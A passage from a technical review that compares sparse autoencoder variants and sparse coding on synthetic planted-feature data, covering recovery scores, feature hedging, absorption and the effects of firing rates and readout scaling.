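To measure the amortisation gap that their theorem predicts, O'Neill and colleagues compared an L1 SAE with three alternatives. The first replaces the single-layer encoder with a multilayer network. The second, sparse coding, has no encoder and instead adjusts the coefficients for each sample step by step to lower the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The third is a hybrid that uses the decoder from a trained ordinary SAE and optimises the coefficients only at test time.

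They then trained the methods with the true coefficients as targets. A multilayer encoder with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher on code MCC than the SAE's encoder, and the gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, the multilayer encoders led by nearly 10% and the hybrid did best.

Most of that lead disappeared when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. The SAE, the hybrid and the multilayer encoders had similar code MCC, while sparse coding scored more than 10% higher. The multilayer encoder learned a dictionary about 10% better than the SAE's, but its codes were only slightly better.

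A grid over the number of features and dimensions, with $K$ at 3 and then at 9, gave the same picture. Sparse coding beat the SAE in nearly every cell. The multilayer encoder was roughly level with the SAE and gained a little as dimensions were added. Sparse coding's lead was largest where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible, which makes sense, since a better search can't find information that the activation doesn't contain. Its lead also survived a comparison across penalty strengths, with a higher code MCC at each L0. (Sparse coding leaves many tiny nonzero coefficients, so its L0 depends on where one draws the line.)

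These experiments are very small. The main comparison used 2,048 samples, half of them for training, and the only standard variant was L1. Because the coefficients have random signs, a latent that copied every positive coefficient of its feature and stayed at zero otherwise would reach a code MCC of only about 0.73 in the default setting. The absolute scores therefore understate how well the encoders work. This affects both the SAE and the multilayer encoder, and doesn't obviously favour either.

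Sparse coding's lead on planted data may be understated, because when O'Neill and colleagues tried least angle regression, a standard algorithm for the same problem, it generally beat their own implementations of all the methods. Sparse coding did not lead on GPT-2 Small, where features from the multilayer encoder had a median automated interpretability score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for both sparse coding and the SAE. O'Neill and colleagues suspect that sparse coding was poorly tuned at that scale, which is plausible.

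### TopK in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues trained four SAE variants that people use on language models, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, with a width and target L0 that matched the data. When all features fired at the same rate, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three variants recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

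They attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents in every sample, which leaves fewer alternative decompositions for training to settle on than a softer constraint does.

Features fire independently, so the number active in a sample varies around 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. Only about one sample in eleven has exactly 20 active features, so TopK's limit is wrong for most samples. BatchTopK was designed for this kind of data. If TopK's limit still helps, it must be by steering training towards good directions.

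Choi and colleagues' results cast doubt on even that version as a general rule. With 3,072 features and equal firing rates, TopK, BatchTopK and L1 all reach a dictionary MCC of 0.98, although L1 has the softest constraint. With twice as many features, L1 scores 0.97 and TopK 0.81, so a hard limit isn't necessary for recovery and doesn't guarantee it.

Something else must explain the difference between the two studies, and it could be interference. By the rough measure $\sqrt{K/d}$, a typical false signal is 0.45 times as large as a true one in the 100-dimensional data and 0.28 times as large in the 768-dimensional data. TopK's advantage over BatchTopK may appear only when interference is severe. Training could also explain the difference, since the variants differ in their auxiliary losses and in how well they tolerate a given learning rate. Lowering the dimension in the larger study's generator,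 with everything else fixed, would help distinguish between these explanations.

TopK's lead over BatchTopK has persisted so far, but it is usually smaller in the newer settings. TopK's dictionary MCC is at least as high in all 16 of them, but the gap is 0.05 or less in 14. Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's better recovery an artifact of their simplified setup, because they saw no comparable advantage on language models. Only their data show JumpReLU failing, as Choi and colleagues did not train it.

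### More features in the same space

Choi and colleagues keep the dimension at 768 and the average number of active features at about 60. They plant 3,072, 6,144, 9,216 or 12,288 random directions and give each SAE the same number of latents. Magnitudes are log-normal and close to 1. They set firing rates with a Zipf distribution, in which the $r$-th most common feature fires with probability proportional to $r^{-\beta}$. An exponent of 0 gives equal rates, and larger exponents concentrate firing in fewer features.

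Each SAE trains for five passes over a million samples. For the TopK family, $k$ is the best of 60, 90 and 120 in each setting. The L1 and ConSDL penalties were tuned separately in each setting to get comparable sparsity. The table gives dictionary MCC, which the paper calls decoder cosine similarity. Standard deviations across seeds are 0.01 or less.

| Features | $\beta$ | L1 | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Matching Pursuit | ConSDL |
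|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 6,144 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
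| | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 9,216 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 12,288 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
| | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
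| | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.92 |

Two unrelated dictionaries of this size would score about 0.15, so anything below 0.2 is close to chance.

When all features fire equally often, L1, the oldest variant, copes best of the existing variants with more features. In the rows with equal firing rates, most variants score about the same at 3,072 features. At 6,144, Matching Pursuit and L1 still recover nearly all the features, while TopK and BatchTopK recover fewer. At 9,216, L1 scores 0.78, and the scores of all the other existing variants have dropped sharply. Unequal L0 doesn't explain L1's lead over TopK there, because the L1 SAE had 63 active latents and the TopK SAE had 60.

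The data don't become much harder over the sweep, since the recovery ratio $K\ln(N/K)/d$ rises only from 0.31 to 0.42. ConSDL still scores 0.98 with 12,288 features, so the samples contain enough information to find the directions, but the SAEs fail to learn them.

The fixed training budget may be part of the reason. Each feature fires in about 19,500 of the million samples when there are 3,072 features, but in only about 4,900 when there are 12,288. The same 39,000 or so updates must also align four times as many latents. The 100-dimensional result fits this explanation, since TopK succeeded there with 32 features per dimension, far more than the 12 at which it collapses here, but with only 3,200 features in total. The total number of features enters recovery theory through a logarithm, but it directly affects how much an SAE must learn. If the budget is the cause, the ranking in the bottom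 half of the table partly reflects how fast the variants learn, and longer training could change it.

The sweep always sets the SAE's width equal to the number of planted features, so it can't separate their effects or test the prediction that L1 SAEs wider than the planted dictionary learn combinations of features.

Matryoshka has a lower dictionary MCC than BatchTopK in 15 of the 16 settings and the same MCC in the other. This is roughly what one should expect from its loss, because the short prefixes must reconstruct the input with too few latents, and without parent features to put there, blends of features give the lowest loss. The gap narrows as firing rates become less equal, from 0.16 to 0.04 at 3,072 features, perhaps because the most common features are then natural candidates for the shortest prefix. These results don't count against Matryoshka's claim to reduce absorption, since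 the data contain nothing to absorb, but they show that using its loss where it isn't needed can lower MCC.

### Unequal firing rates

The clearest reversal in these experiments is between L1 and TopK. At all four sizes, L1 is level with or ahead of TopK when $\beta$ is 0 or 0.5, and behind when $\beta$ is 0.7 or 1.0. With 6,144 features, for example, L1 leads by 0.10 at $\beta = 0.5$ and trails by 0.33 at $\beta = 0.7$. The L0 values don't match exactly, but L1 usually had more active latents than TopK on both sides of the reversal.

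Matching Pursuit breaks down at the same point, and more abruptly. With 3,072 features, its score falls from 0.93 to 0.25. Recovery theory suggests that greedy selection should struggle when active features have similar magnitudes, as they do here. But similar magnitudes alone weren't enough to make it fail, since Matching Pursuit scored 0.99 with equal rates at the two smaller sizes. Choi and colleagues did not vary the magnitudes, so a steeper distribution might still help.

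Both variants could fail between 0.5 and 0.7 because the generator makes some features fire in every sample. The Zipf formula can assign a feature a probability above 1, which the generator then cuts to 1. At 0.5, the most common feature fires in about half the samples or fewer. At 0.7, one or two features fire in every sample, and at 1.0 six do. The cut also lowers the average number of active features at 1.0 from 60 to about 50. The reversal may therefore reflect sensitivity to a few features that are always on, and so not sparse, rather than to a long tail of rare ones. Capping the highest firing rates at, say, 10% would distinguish between these two explanations.

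The long-tailed data of Korznikov and colleagues have no constant features, and firing rates range from about three in a million to six in a hundred. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7–9% at the same explained variance. TopK's lead over BatchTopK under unequal rates appears in both studies, though it is far larger in this one. The evidence for its lead over L1 comes only from the Zipf data.

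Recovery percentages can mislead when firing rates differ this much. The recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. If recovery ran strictly in order of frequency, starting with the most frequent feature, TopK's 43% would cover about 99% of all firings, and the other variants' 7–9% would cover 50–60%. The features TopK missed would then hardly matter for describing a typical activation, but they would matter a great deal to somebody looking for a rare, dangerous behaviour. Matryoshka was a partial exception, as it recovered slightly more mid-frequency features and missed some of the most frequent ones.

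Making some features fire more often than others lowers TopK's dictionary MCC from 0.98 to 0.75 with 3,072 features, but raises it from 0.18 to 0.36 with 12,288. Frequent features help when the SAE can't learn every feature in the training time available.

O'Neill and colleagues found a similar split when they repeated their experiments with a Zipf exponent of 1. Code MCC rose from about 0.6 to 0.8 when the encoder trained on the true coefficients, and from about 0.75 to 0.85 when it had the true dictionary. When the methods had to learn both the coefficients and the dictionary, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. Sparse coding still scored highest, but by a smaller margin. Unequal firing rates seem to make coefficients easier to infer and directions harder to learn, although common features in this generator also have larger magnitudes, which may explain some of the gain.

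Choi and colleagues separated encoder errors from dictionary errors more directly by freezing each trained decoder and replacing the encoder's output with coefficients optimised for each sample. For L1 with 3,072 equally frequent features, this raised code MCC from 0.83 to 0.98, a substantial amortisation gap. At an exponent of 1, it raised the score only from 0.18 to 0.21, because better inference can't correct a dictionary whose directions are wrong.

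### Reconstruction gives a different order

For TopK and BatchTopK, explained variance is the fairer test of what the designers claimed.

TopK's claimed advantage over L1 largely holds. It explains more variance in 14 of the 16 settings, ties in one and trails in one. In 12 of the 14 settings where it leads, it also uses fewer active latents. TopK explains more variance even in some settings where its dictionary is worse. For example, with 12,288 equally frequent features, it explains 40% of the variance and L1 explains 27%, although L1's dictionary MCC is twice as high. Shrinkage probably accounts for some of L1's deficit, because optimising the coefficients for a fixed L1 decoder raised its explained variance from 66% to 89% in the easiest setting.

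BatchTopK does less well, although the number of active features varies between samples throughout this sweep, which should favour it. It explains more variance than TopK in only five settings, each time with at least 15 more active latents, and less in ten. An exact comparison is hard because a trained BatchTopK SAE applies one fixed threshold, so its L0 can differ from the chosen $k$. But these results don't support the claim that BatchTopK reconstructs better at equal L0.

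A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct the data better than other variants without recovering the true features. With 12,288 equally frequent features, Matching Pursuit explains 57% of the variance, the most of any existing variant, but its dictionary is close to random.

### ConSDL, a method tested by its designers

ConSDL (Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning) uses sparse coding during training. For each sample, it uses FISTA, an iterative solver, to find the non-negative coefficients that minimise reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. It then keeps the selected latents and refits their magnitudes without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage the penalty caused. It updates the decoder only after this refit. An extra loss term pushes apart the directions of latents that are active on the same sample when those directions are too similar.

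Its dictionary MCC is at least 0.92 and its code MCC at least 0.90 in all 16 settings. No other method in the sweep comes close to that throughout, and the margins are far too large to be seed noise. The results also agree with the smaller sparse coding experiments of O'Neill and colleagues, so optimising each sample has an advantage in two generators that differ in size, coefficient signs and whether $K$ is exact.

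The margin is somewhat less convincing because Choi and colleagues designed the method, the generator and the tuning procedure, and because the data match the method's assumptions exactly, with non-negative coefficients on fixed directions. Random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a cosine similarity above 0.2, so the term that pushes similar latents apart almost never conflicts with the true directions. That term could do harm if features that fire together also point in similar directions. Even where ConSDL's directions are right, it can activate too many latents. At an exponent of 1, it activates 103 to 128 per sample when only about 50 features are active.

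Optimising each sample may not be enough without refitting and the similarity term. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, a version without either left 9,767 of 12,288 latents dead. Adding only refitting removed the dead latents but left thousands of near-duplicates. At that width, the full method takes about ten times as long to train per token as a TopK SAE, and over 20 times as long to run.

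The comparison also includes iSAE, a recent method that keeps the largest coefficients by absolute value and regularises the decoder so that different sparse codes give different activations. It scored 0.86 with 3,072 equally frequent features and 0.19 with 6,144. These data have no negative coefficients, so allowing them gave iSAE no advantage.

On real activations, Choi and colleagues measure agreement between training runs with different seeds. Across two vision models and two language models, agreement was 0.84 for ConSDL's dictionaries and 0.78 for its codes. They report gains of 17.6% and 35.9% over the average of six SAEs. The gains over the strongest competitor on each measure are smaller, averaging 1.9% and 13.3%.

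In their planted data, agreement between seeds tracks recovery more closely for codes than for dictionaries, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 over the whole sweep. Dictionary agreement was especially misleading for Matching Pursuit. With 3,072 features and an exponent of 0.7, its dictionaries agreed with each other at 0.60 but with the planted directions at only 0.25, so separate runs had converged on similar wrong answers. For its codes, agreement and recovery were both 0.12. ConSDL's 13.3% gain in code agreement is therefore better evidence of improved recovery than its small gain in dictionary agreement.

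### How many features fire at once

These sweeps vary true sparsity less than any other property. Korznikov and colleagues and Choi and colleagues each use a single intended average sparsity, so they can't show whether the ranking of L1, TopK and BatchTopK depends on sparsity. O'Neill and colleagues do vary the number of active features, $K$, and sparse coding beats the L1 SAE at both $K = 3$ and $K = 9$.

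Cui and colleagues' reweighted SAE helps more when more features fire at once, but this benefit may not carry over to synthetic data with more features. If feature directions are random and firing rates are equal, the variances that set its weights would differ across dimensions by about 10% for the 200 features in their data, but by only about 1% for 12,288 features.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) compare their method, group bias adaptation, with TopK on synthetic data. They vary TopK's $k$ from 3 to 125 but keep the data at three active features per sample. Group bias adaptation has no sparsity penalty and no fixed $k$. It adjusts each latent's bias during training so that the latent fires rarely but doesn't die. They prove that a simplified version recovers all the planted features under certain conditions on the data.

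Only the lowest end of that range compares the methods at the true sparsity. At $k=125$, an SAE can use almost as many latents as the data have dimensions (128), so nearly any dictionary could in principle reconstruct the data well, and the loss does little to favor the planted one. The range therefore tests how much a badly chosen $k$ worsens TopK's results, which matters because nobody knows the right $k$ for a language model. It does not show which method recovers more features when both have suitable settings.

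Chen and colleagues also motivate their method with the view that L1 SAEs learn consistent features across seeds and TopK SAEs don't. In the 16-setting sweep, which type is more consistent depends on the firing rates. L1 dictionaries agree between seeds at least as well as TopK dictionaries when $\beta$ is 0 or 0.5, and less well in every setting where $\beta$ is 0.7 or 1.0. On the four real models, average agreement between seeds is almost the same, at 0.74 for L1 and 0.73 for TopK.

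## Small experiments with correlated features

A language model's features rarely fire independently. For example, a feature for French text should often fire alongside one for accented letters and hardly ever alongside one for Python code. In experiments with two to 50 planted features, how much such correlations harmed an SAE depended on whether it had a latent for every feature and whether it could activate enough latents at once. The sweeps with independent features kept both conditions close to ideal.

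### Two features and one latent

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies an SAE with a single latent and two perpendicular planted features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each with magnitude 1. In the simplest case, $f_2$ is a child feature that fires only when $f_1$ does, so every nonempty sample is either $f_1$, with probability $p_1$, or $f_1+f_2$, with probability $p_{12}$. An ideal latent would point along $f_1$ and have no component along $f_2$.

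To check whether this minimises the error, let the latent's unit direction $w$ lie at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$, so that $w = \cos\theta\, f_1 + \sin\theta\, f_2$. The encoder and decoder share this direction, and there are no biases. The SAE reconstructs $x$ as $(w\cdot x)\,w$, which leaves a squared error of $\|x\|^2 - (w\cdot x)^2$. This is $\sin^2\theta$ for the sample $f_1$ and $1-\sin 2\theta$ for the sample $f_1+f_2$. The expected error is therefore

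$$E(\theta) = p_1 \sin^2\theta + p_{12}\,(1-\sin 2\theta),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p_{12}}{p_1}.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the slope of the error is $-2p_{12}$, so tilting the latent towards $f_2$ lowers the error if the two features ever fire together. If the two kinds of sample each have probability one half, the best angle is about 31.7°, which cuts the error from 0.50 to 0.19. The best tilt is small if the child is rare, and approaches 45° if the parent almost never fires alone. This mixing is called hedging, and it comes entirely from the reconstruction error.

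Chanin and colleagues trained single-latent L1 SAEs on four versions of this data. In every version $f_1$ fires in a quarter of the samples, and only the probability that $f_2$ fires differs.

| Relation | Chance of $f_2$ with $f_1$ | Chance of $f_2$ without $f_1$ | What one latent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | $f_1$ alone |
| Parent and child | 0.2 | 0 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$ |
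| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | $f_1$ plus some $f_2$, if the L1 penalty is weak |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | $f_1$ minus some $f_2$ |

For the parent and child, the formula gives an angle of 13.3°, so the latent's $f_2$ component should be 0.24 times its $f_1$ component. In the trained SAE, the ratio was about a quarter.

The SAE's decoder bias, which adds the same vector to every reconstruction, explains the other rows. The bias can supply the average amount of $f_2$, so the latent only has to correct for how far $f_2$ departs from that average when $f_1$ fires. If the features are independent, there is nothing to correct and the latent contains no $f_2$, although the bias wrongly includes $f_2$ at a size of 0.2, its firing rate. The latent adds some $f_2$ when the correlation is positive and subtracts some when it is negative.

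A stronger L1 penalty removed the mixing only under positive correlation. In that case, a latent that includes $f_2$ also fires when $f_2$ appears alone, which raises the penalty. The penalty doesn't discourage hedging in the other two cases, because a child feature never appears without its parent and a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

At full width, with two latents, the SAE recovered both features perfectly under positive and negative correlation, even with the weak penalty that had previously allowed hedging. Correlation was harmful only at half width, which is the main evidence that width and firing correlation interact. The full-width result is consistent with Dorrell's condition for a stable dictionary, since each feature still sometimes fires without the other. A second latent doesn't help parent and child features in the same way, because it replaces hedging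 with absorption.

This result could be fragile because it comes from L1 SAEs with two perpendicular features of constant magnitude. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* found earlier that having a latent for every feature isn't always enough to recover the features. Its data have two sets of two features, like two colours and two shapes, and each sample contains exactly one feature from each set. A small trained network stores the four features in two dimensions, with the members of a set pointing in opposite directions. L1 SAEs trained on that network's activations mostly learned the four combinations, such as "red circle", instead of the four features.

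As with SAEs wider than the planted dictionary, the L1 penalty favours combinations. When both features have magnitude 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{2}$ using a combination and 2 using the separate features. The problem shrank but didn't disappear when 75% of samples contained a single feature. The planted directions then have a lower average penalty than the combinations (1.25 against 1.41 for magnitudes of 1), so the SAEs that still learned combinations had probably got stuck during training. An extra penalty on similar decoder directions didn't help, because the four combinations are as far apart as the four features.

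### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still hedge if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each active in 40% of samples, so two were active on average. Feature 0 had a firing correlation of 0.4 with each of features 1 to 4, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, training moved it away, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each picked up a positive component of feature 0. When they reversed the sign of the correlation, the component became negative.

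The reason resembles the one-latent case. Suppose latent $i$ fires on a sample that also contains feature $j$, but the limit on active latents excludes latent $j$. Tilting latent $i$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ towards $f_j$ then recovers part of the missing feature, so the error on such samples falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On all other samples it rises only with $\varepsilon^2$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that the slope of the expected error is

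$$-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A],$$

where $A$ is the event that latent $i$ fires while feature $j$ is present but excluded, and $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the magnitudes. The planted dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum when L0 is too low.

The proof doesn't fully match the experiments. Magnitudes are positive, so the formula always predicts positive mixing, even for features that are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. In training, uncorrelated features didn't mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed negatively. The likely explanation is again the decoder bias, which the trained SAEs have and the proof leaves out. The proof therefore shows that SAEs without biases are pushed to mix features, and the experiments suggest that with a bias, they mix features only when the features are correlated, with the same sign as the correlation.

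The pattern also holds with 50 features in 100 dimensions, random correlations and an average of 11 active features. With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the most frequent features were worst affected. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were still correct. When L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE ended with the right features, but when it rose from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. A training procedure that adjusts L0 should therefore start above its target and decrease L0 from there.

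Variants are usually compared by plotting reconstruction error against L0, which can rank an SAE that found mixtures of features above one that found the true features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE holding the exact planted directions had 4.88. The order could change at an L0 of 11, so a comparison at a single L0 can favour a variant by accident. The reconstruction claims for TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK all come from language models, where nobody knows the true sparsity.

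The best L0 also depends on the SAE's width, and a narrow SAE needs a lower L0 than a wide one. With 25 latents for the 50 features, the cleanest SAEs had an L0 near 7.6, which is the average number active among the 25 most frequent features rather than among all 50. Some hedging remained even at that L0 because the SAEs were too narrow.

To detect a wrong L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. Mixtures that share a component point in similar directions, so the average should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in their planted data. On a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, this measure and a test of predicting known concepts both suggested an L0 of about 200 to 250, while most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate is plausible but rough, because some curves are nearly flat over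 a wide range. A low average also doesn't prove that the directions are right, since the colour-and-shape combinations were as dissimilar as the true features.

### Combinations that never occur in training

Features that are correlated in the training data can also appear in new combinations at test time. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tests this by withholding some combinations from training. Its smallest case has three features in two dimensions. In training, feature 2 fires with feature 1 or with feature 3, and features 1 and 3 fire together only in the test.

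A linear probe, which draws a straight boundary through activation space, loses accuracy after this change. Suppose the probe must decide whether feature 1 is above half strength. In training, feature 2 moves the activation back and forth along its own direction, so the boundary has to run parallel to $f_2$. In the test, feature 3 moves the activation instead, so the boundary should run parallel to $f_3$. By the paper's formula, if the three directions are 120° apart and feature 1's is twice as long as the others, a probe that makes no mistakes in training is right only 75% of the time on the new pair.

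SAEs failed here too. An SAE with an extra encoder layer inferred the coefficients almost perfectly for the pairs seen in training, but it represented samples of the new pair using those training pairs. The encoder probably caused the failure, since the SAE handled all three features well in training. Sparse coding recovered the new pair.

The larger experiments have 50 to 10,000 features, usually with ten active. Feature 1 fires only with features from the first half of the list in training and only with features from the second half in the test. The task is again to tell whether feature 1 is above half strength, this time with a classifier trained on each method's codes. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues supplied the planted directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on the new combinations at every size. When sparse coding learned the directions itself, it beat a probe on the raw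 activations with up to 500 features (0.92 against 0.83) but did worse than the probe with more. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, they froze each trained decoder, as Choi and colleagues did, and replaced the encoder with FISTA. This made little difference for L1 and JumpReLU, and code MCC stayed far below the 0.75 to 0.95 that sparse coding reached with its own dictionary. They conclude that the bottleneck is the dictionary, not the encoder.

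TopK with 100 features is an exception that deserves more weight than it gets in the paper. Its decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the planted ones, and FISTA with that dictionary reached a code MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. In a separate sweep over training-set size, TopK's own encoder levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even on familiar combinations, and about half of the latents it activated were wrong. The encoder therefore seems to be the problem for TopK at this size. This fits the sweeps with independent features, where replacing the encoder helped most when the dictionary was good.

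The SAEs had very different L0, so TopK's better dictionary isn't clear evidence that TopK is the better variant. When ten of the 100 features were active, the L1 and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents. An L0 that far above the true number of active features can by itself make a dictionary worse, so a fair comparison would have tuned the L1 and JumpReLU penalties first.

Too little training data is a simpler explanation for the failures at large sizes. The size sweep used 5,000 training samples throughout, so with 5,000 features and ten active per sample, each feature appeared about ten times. In Choi and colleagues' data, each feature appeared thousands of times, and ConSDL recovered more than 12,000 features. Too little data doesn't explain the result with 100 features, though. In that test, sparse coding's code MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000,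 while the L1 and TopK SAEs barely improved with up to 100,000 samples and JumpReLU got worse.

It is unclear whether TopK still learns a good dictionary as the number of features grows. In the paper's text, the cosine similarity is only 0.2 to 0.35 with 5,000 features, and 3% of the latents TopK activated were correct. But according to a figure caption, the similarity stays above 0.9 at every size.

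### Stretched activations

All of these generators treat every direction of activation space alike, but *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) accounts for a model's readout, which amplifies some directions more than others. The readout is the final linear layer, which turns activations into output scores, and its condition number is the ratio of its largest amplification to its smallest. At a condition number of 100, an error along the most amplified direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as an equal error along the least amplified one. An SAE trained on the output scores therefore concentrates on a few directions.

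Xiao and Wilson planted 16 features in eight dimensions, with two active per sample, and trained TopK SAEs with the correct number of active latents. They scored recovery with a version of dictionary MCC that keeps the sign of each cosine. As the condition number rose from 1 to 100, recovery fell from 0.91 to 0.51. Undoing the amplification before training necessarily restored it to 0.91, because the SAE then receives the same data in every case.

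Removing the amplification doesn't always help. When the features were planted in the amplified space instead, SAEs trained on the output scores reached 0.84, while SAEs trained after the correction reached only 0.48. The readout was the same in both experiments. The results depended on whether the SAE was trained in the space where the features had been planted, and on a real model nobody knows which space that is.

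To test how far the result depends on other settings, a factorial experiment varied directional correlation (0 or 0.7), the number of active features (one, two or four), the condition number (1 or 100) and the learning rate (two values). With four choices of coordinates and three seeds, this made 288 trained SAEs. At a condition number of 1, removing the amplification made no difference. At 100, removing it raised average recovery in 10 of the 12 settings, but the features were always planted before amplification, which should favour removal. Three seeds per setting are too few to say much about the two exceptions.

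This experiment varies directional correlation rather than firing correlation, so it neither supports nor weakens the results on hedging. It also uses a single SAE design, so it is only indirectly relevant to variants. Stretching the data lowered TopK's recovery by about 0.4, more than most of the gaps between TopK and BatchTopK in the independent sweeps. Two studies could therefore disagree about a variant because they scaled their activations differently.

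Xiao and Wilson also tested whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two are correlated. In another set of planted data, whitening identified the active features better than removing the amplification in 34 of 36 paired runs. Nobody has tested whether it helps all SAE variants equally.

### Comparisons between variants

Few of these experiments were designed to rank variants, and the direct comparisons are mostly on language models. To measure hedging without planted features, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had hedged, its direction should lose the part that a new latent covers. They measured how far the old latents' directions moved within the space spanned by the new ones, beyond the movement expected with random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell steeply as width rose from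 128 to 65,536 latents but never reached zero.

BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than L1 SAEs by this measure. This fits the two-feature experiment, where a strong L1 penalty prevented hedging between positively correlated features. It may be an advantage of L1 that its users rarely mention. But differences in training settings may explain part of the gap. The BatchTopK SAEs had a learning rate about four times as high. In the comparison across widths, they also had an L0 of 25, against roughly 50 for the L1 SAEs, and BatchTopK hedged more at very low L0.

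JumpReLU has a better-supported advantage over BatchTopK, though only when L0 is high. In the data with 50 planted features, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the correct L0 of 11 over a wide range of penalties, so a badly chosen penalty did less harm. On Gemma-2-2B, the two variants predicted known concepts about equally well at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU's separate threshold for each latent explains the difference. They trained JumpReLU with a later recipe than the original, so the advantage may not apply to every JumpReLU SAE.

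The evidence from held-out combinations agrees with the earlier sweeps about sparse coding, as long as there is enough data to learn the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained Matching Pursuit along with other SAEs, but their conclusions treat them all together. Matryoshka should hedge more than an ordinary SAE because its short prefixes act as narrow SAEs. This drawback matters most on feature trees.

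None of these studies compared TopK with BatchTopK on features that fire together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK because the designs are so similar. But positive correlations make the number of active features vary more from sample to sample, and BatchTopK can adapt to that while TopK can't. If BatchTopK is better at recovering planted features, the difference should appear on positively correlated data.

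## Small experiments with parent and child features

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption, a failure that can arise whenever a child feature fires only with its parent. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named it in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language-model SAE they tested. They also reproduced it with planted features, which shows why it happens.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

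Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features of magnitude 1 in 50 dimensions. One feature fired in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one of the rarer features, the child, fire only alongside the common one, the parent. The child still fired in 5% of samples. The parent's latent no longer fired when the child was present, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the parent and child directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features.

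Their proof explains this with a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1, which measures how much of the parent the child's latent has taken over. The parent's latent has encoder direction $f_p - \delta f_c$ and decoder direction $f_p$. The child's latent has encoder direction $f_c$ and decoder direction $f_c + \delta f_p$. On a sample with both features, the two latents activate at $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

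$$(1-\delta) f_p + (f_c + \delta f_p) = f_p + f_c.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so only the penalty matters. The parent fires alone in 20% of samples and with the child in 5%, so the average total activation is

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (2-\delta) = 0.30 - 0.05\,\delta.$$

Any L1 penalty, however weak, therefore favours full absorption. If the decoder directions must have unit length, the child's latent has to activate more strongly, and the total falls to 0.27 instead of 0.25. The total still keeps falling as $\delta$ increases to 1.

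With a limit on the number of active latents, unlike with an L1 penalty, partial absorption has no benefit because both latents still fire. Full absorption lowers the average count from 0.30 to 0.25, which helps only if the limit is below 0.30 or if other features need the freed latent. TopK and BatchTopK should therefore absorb less than L1 when the L0 limit is loose, and as readily as L1 when it is tight.

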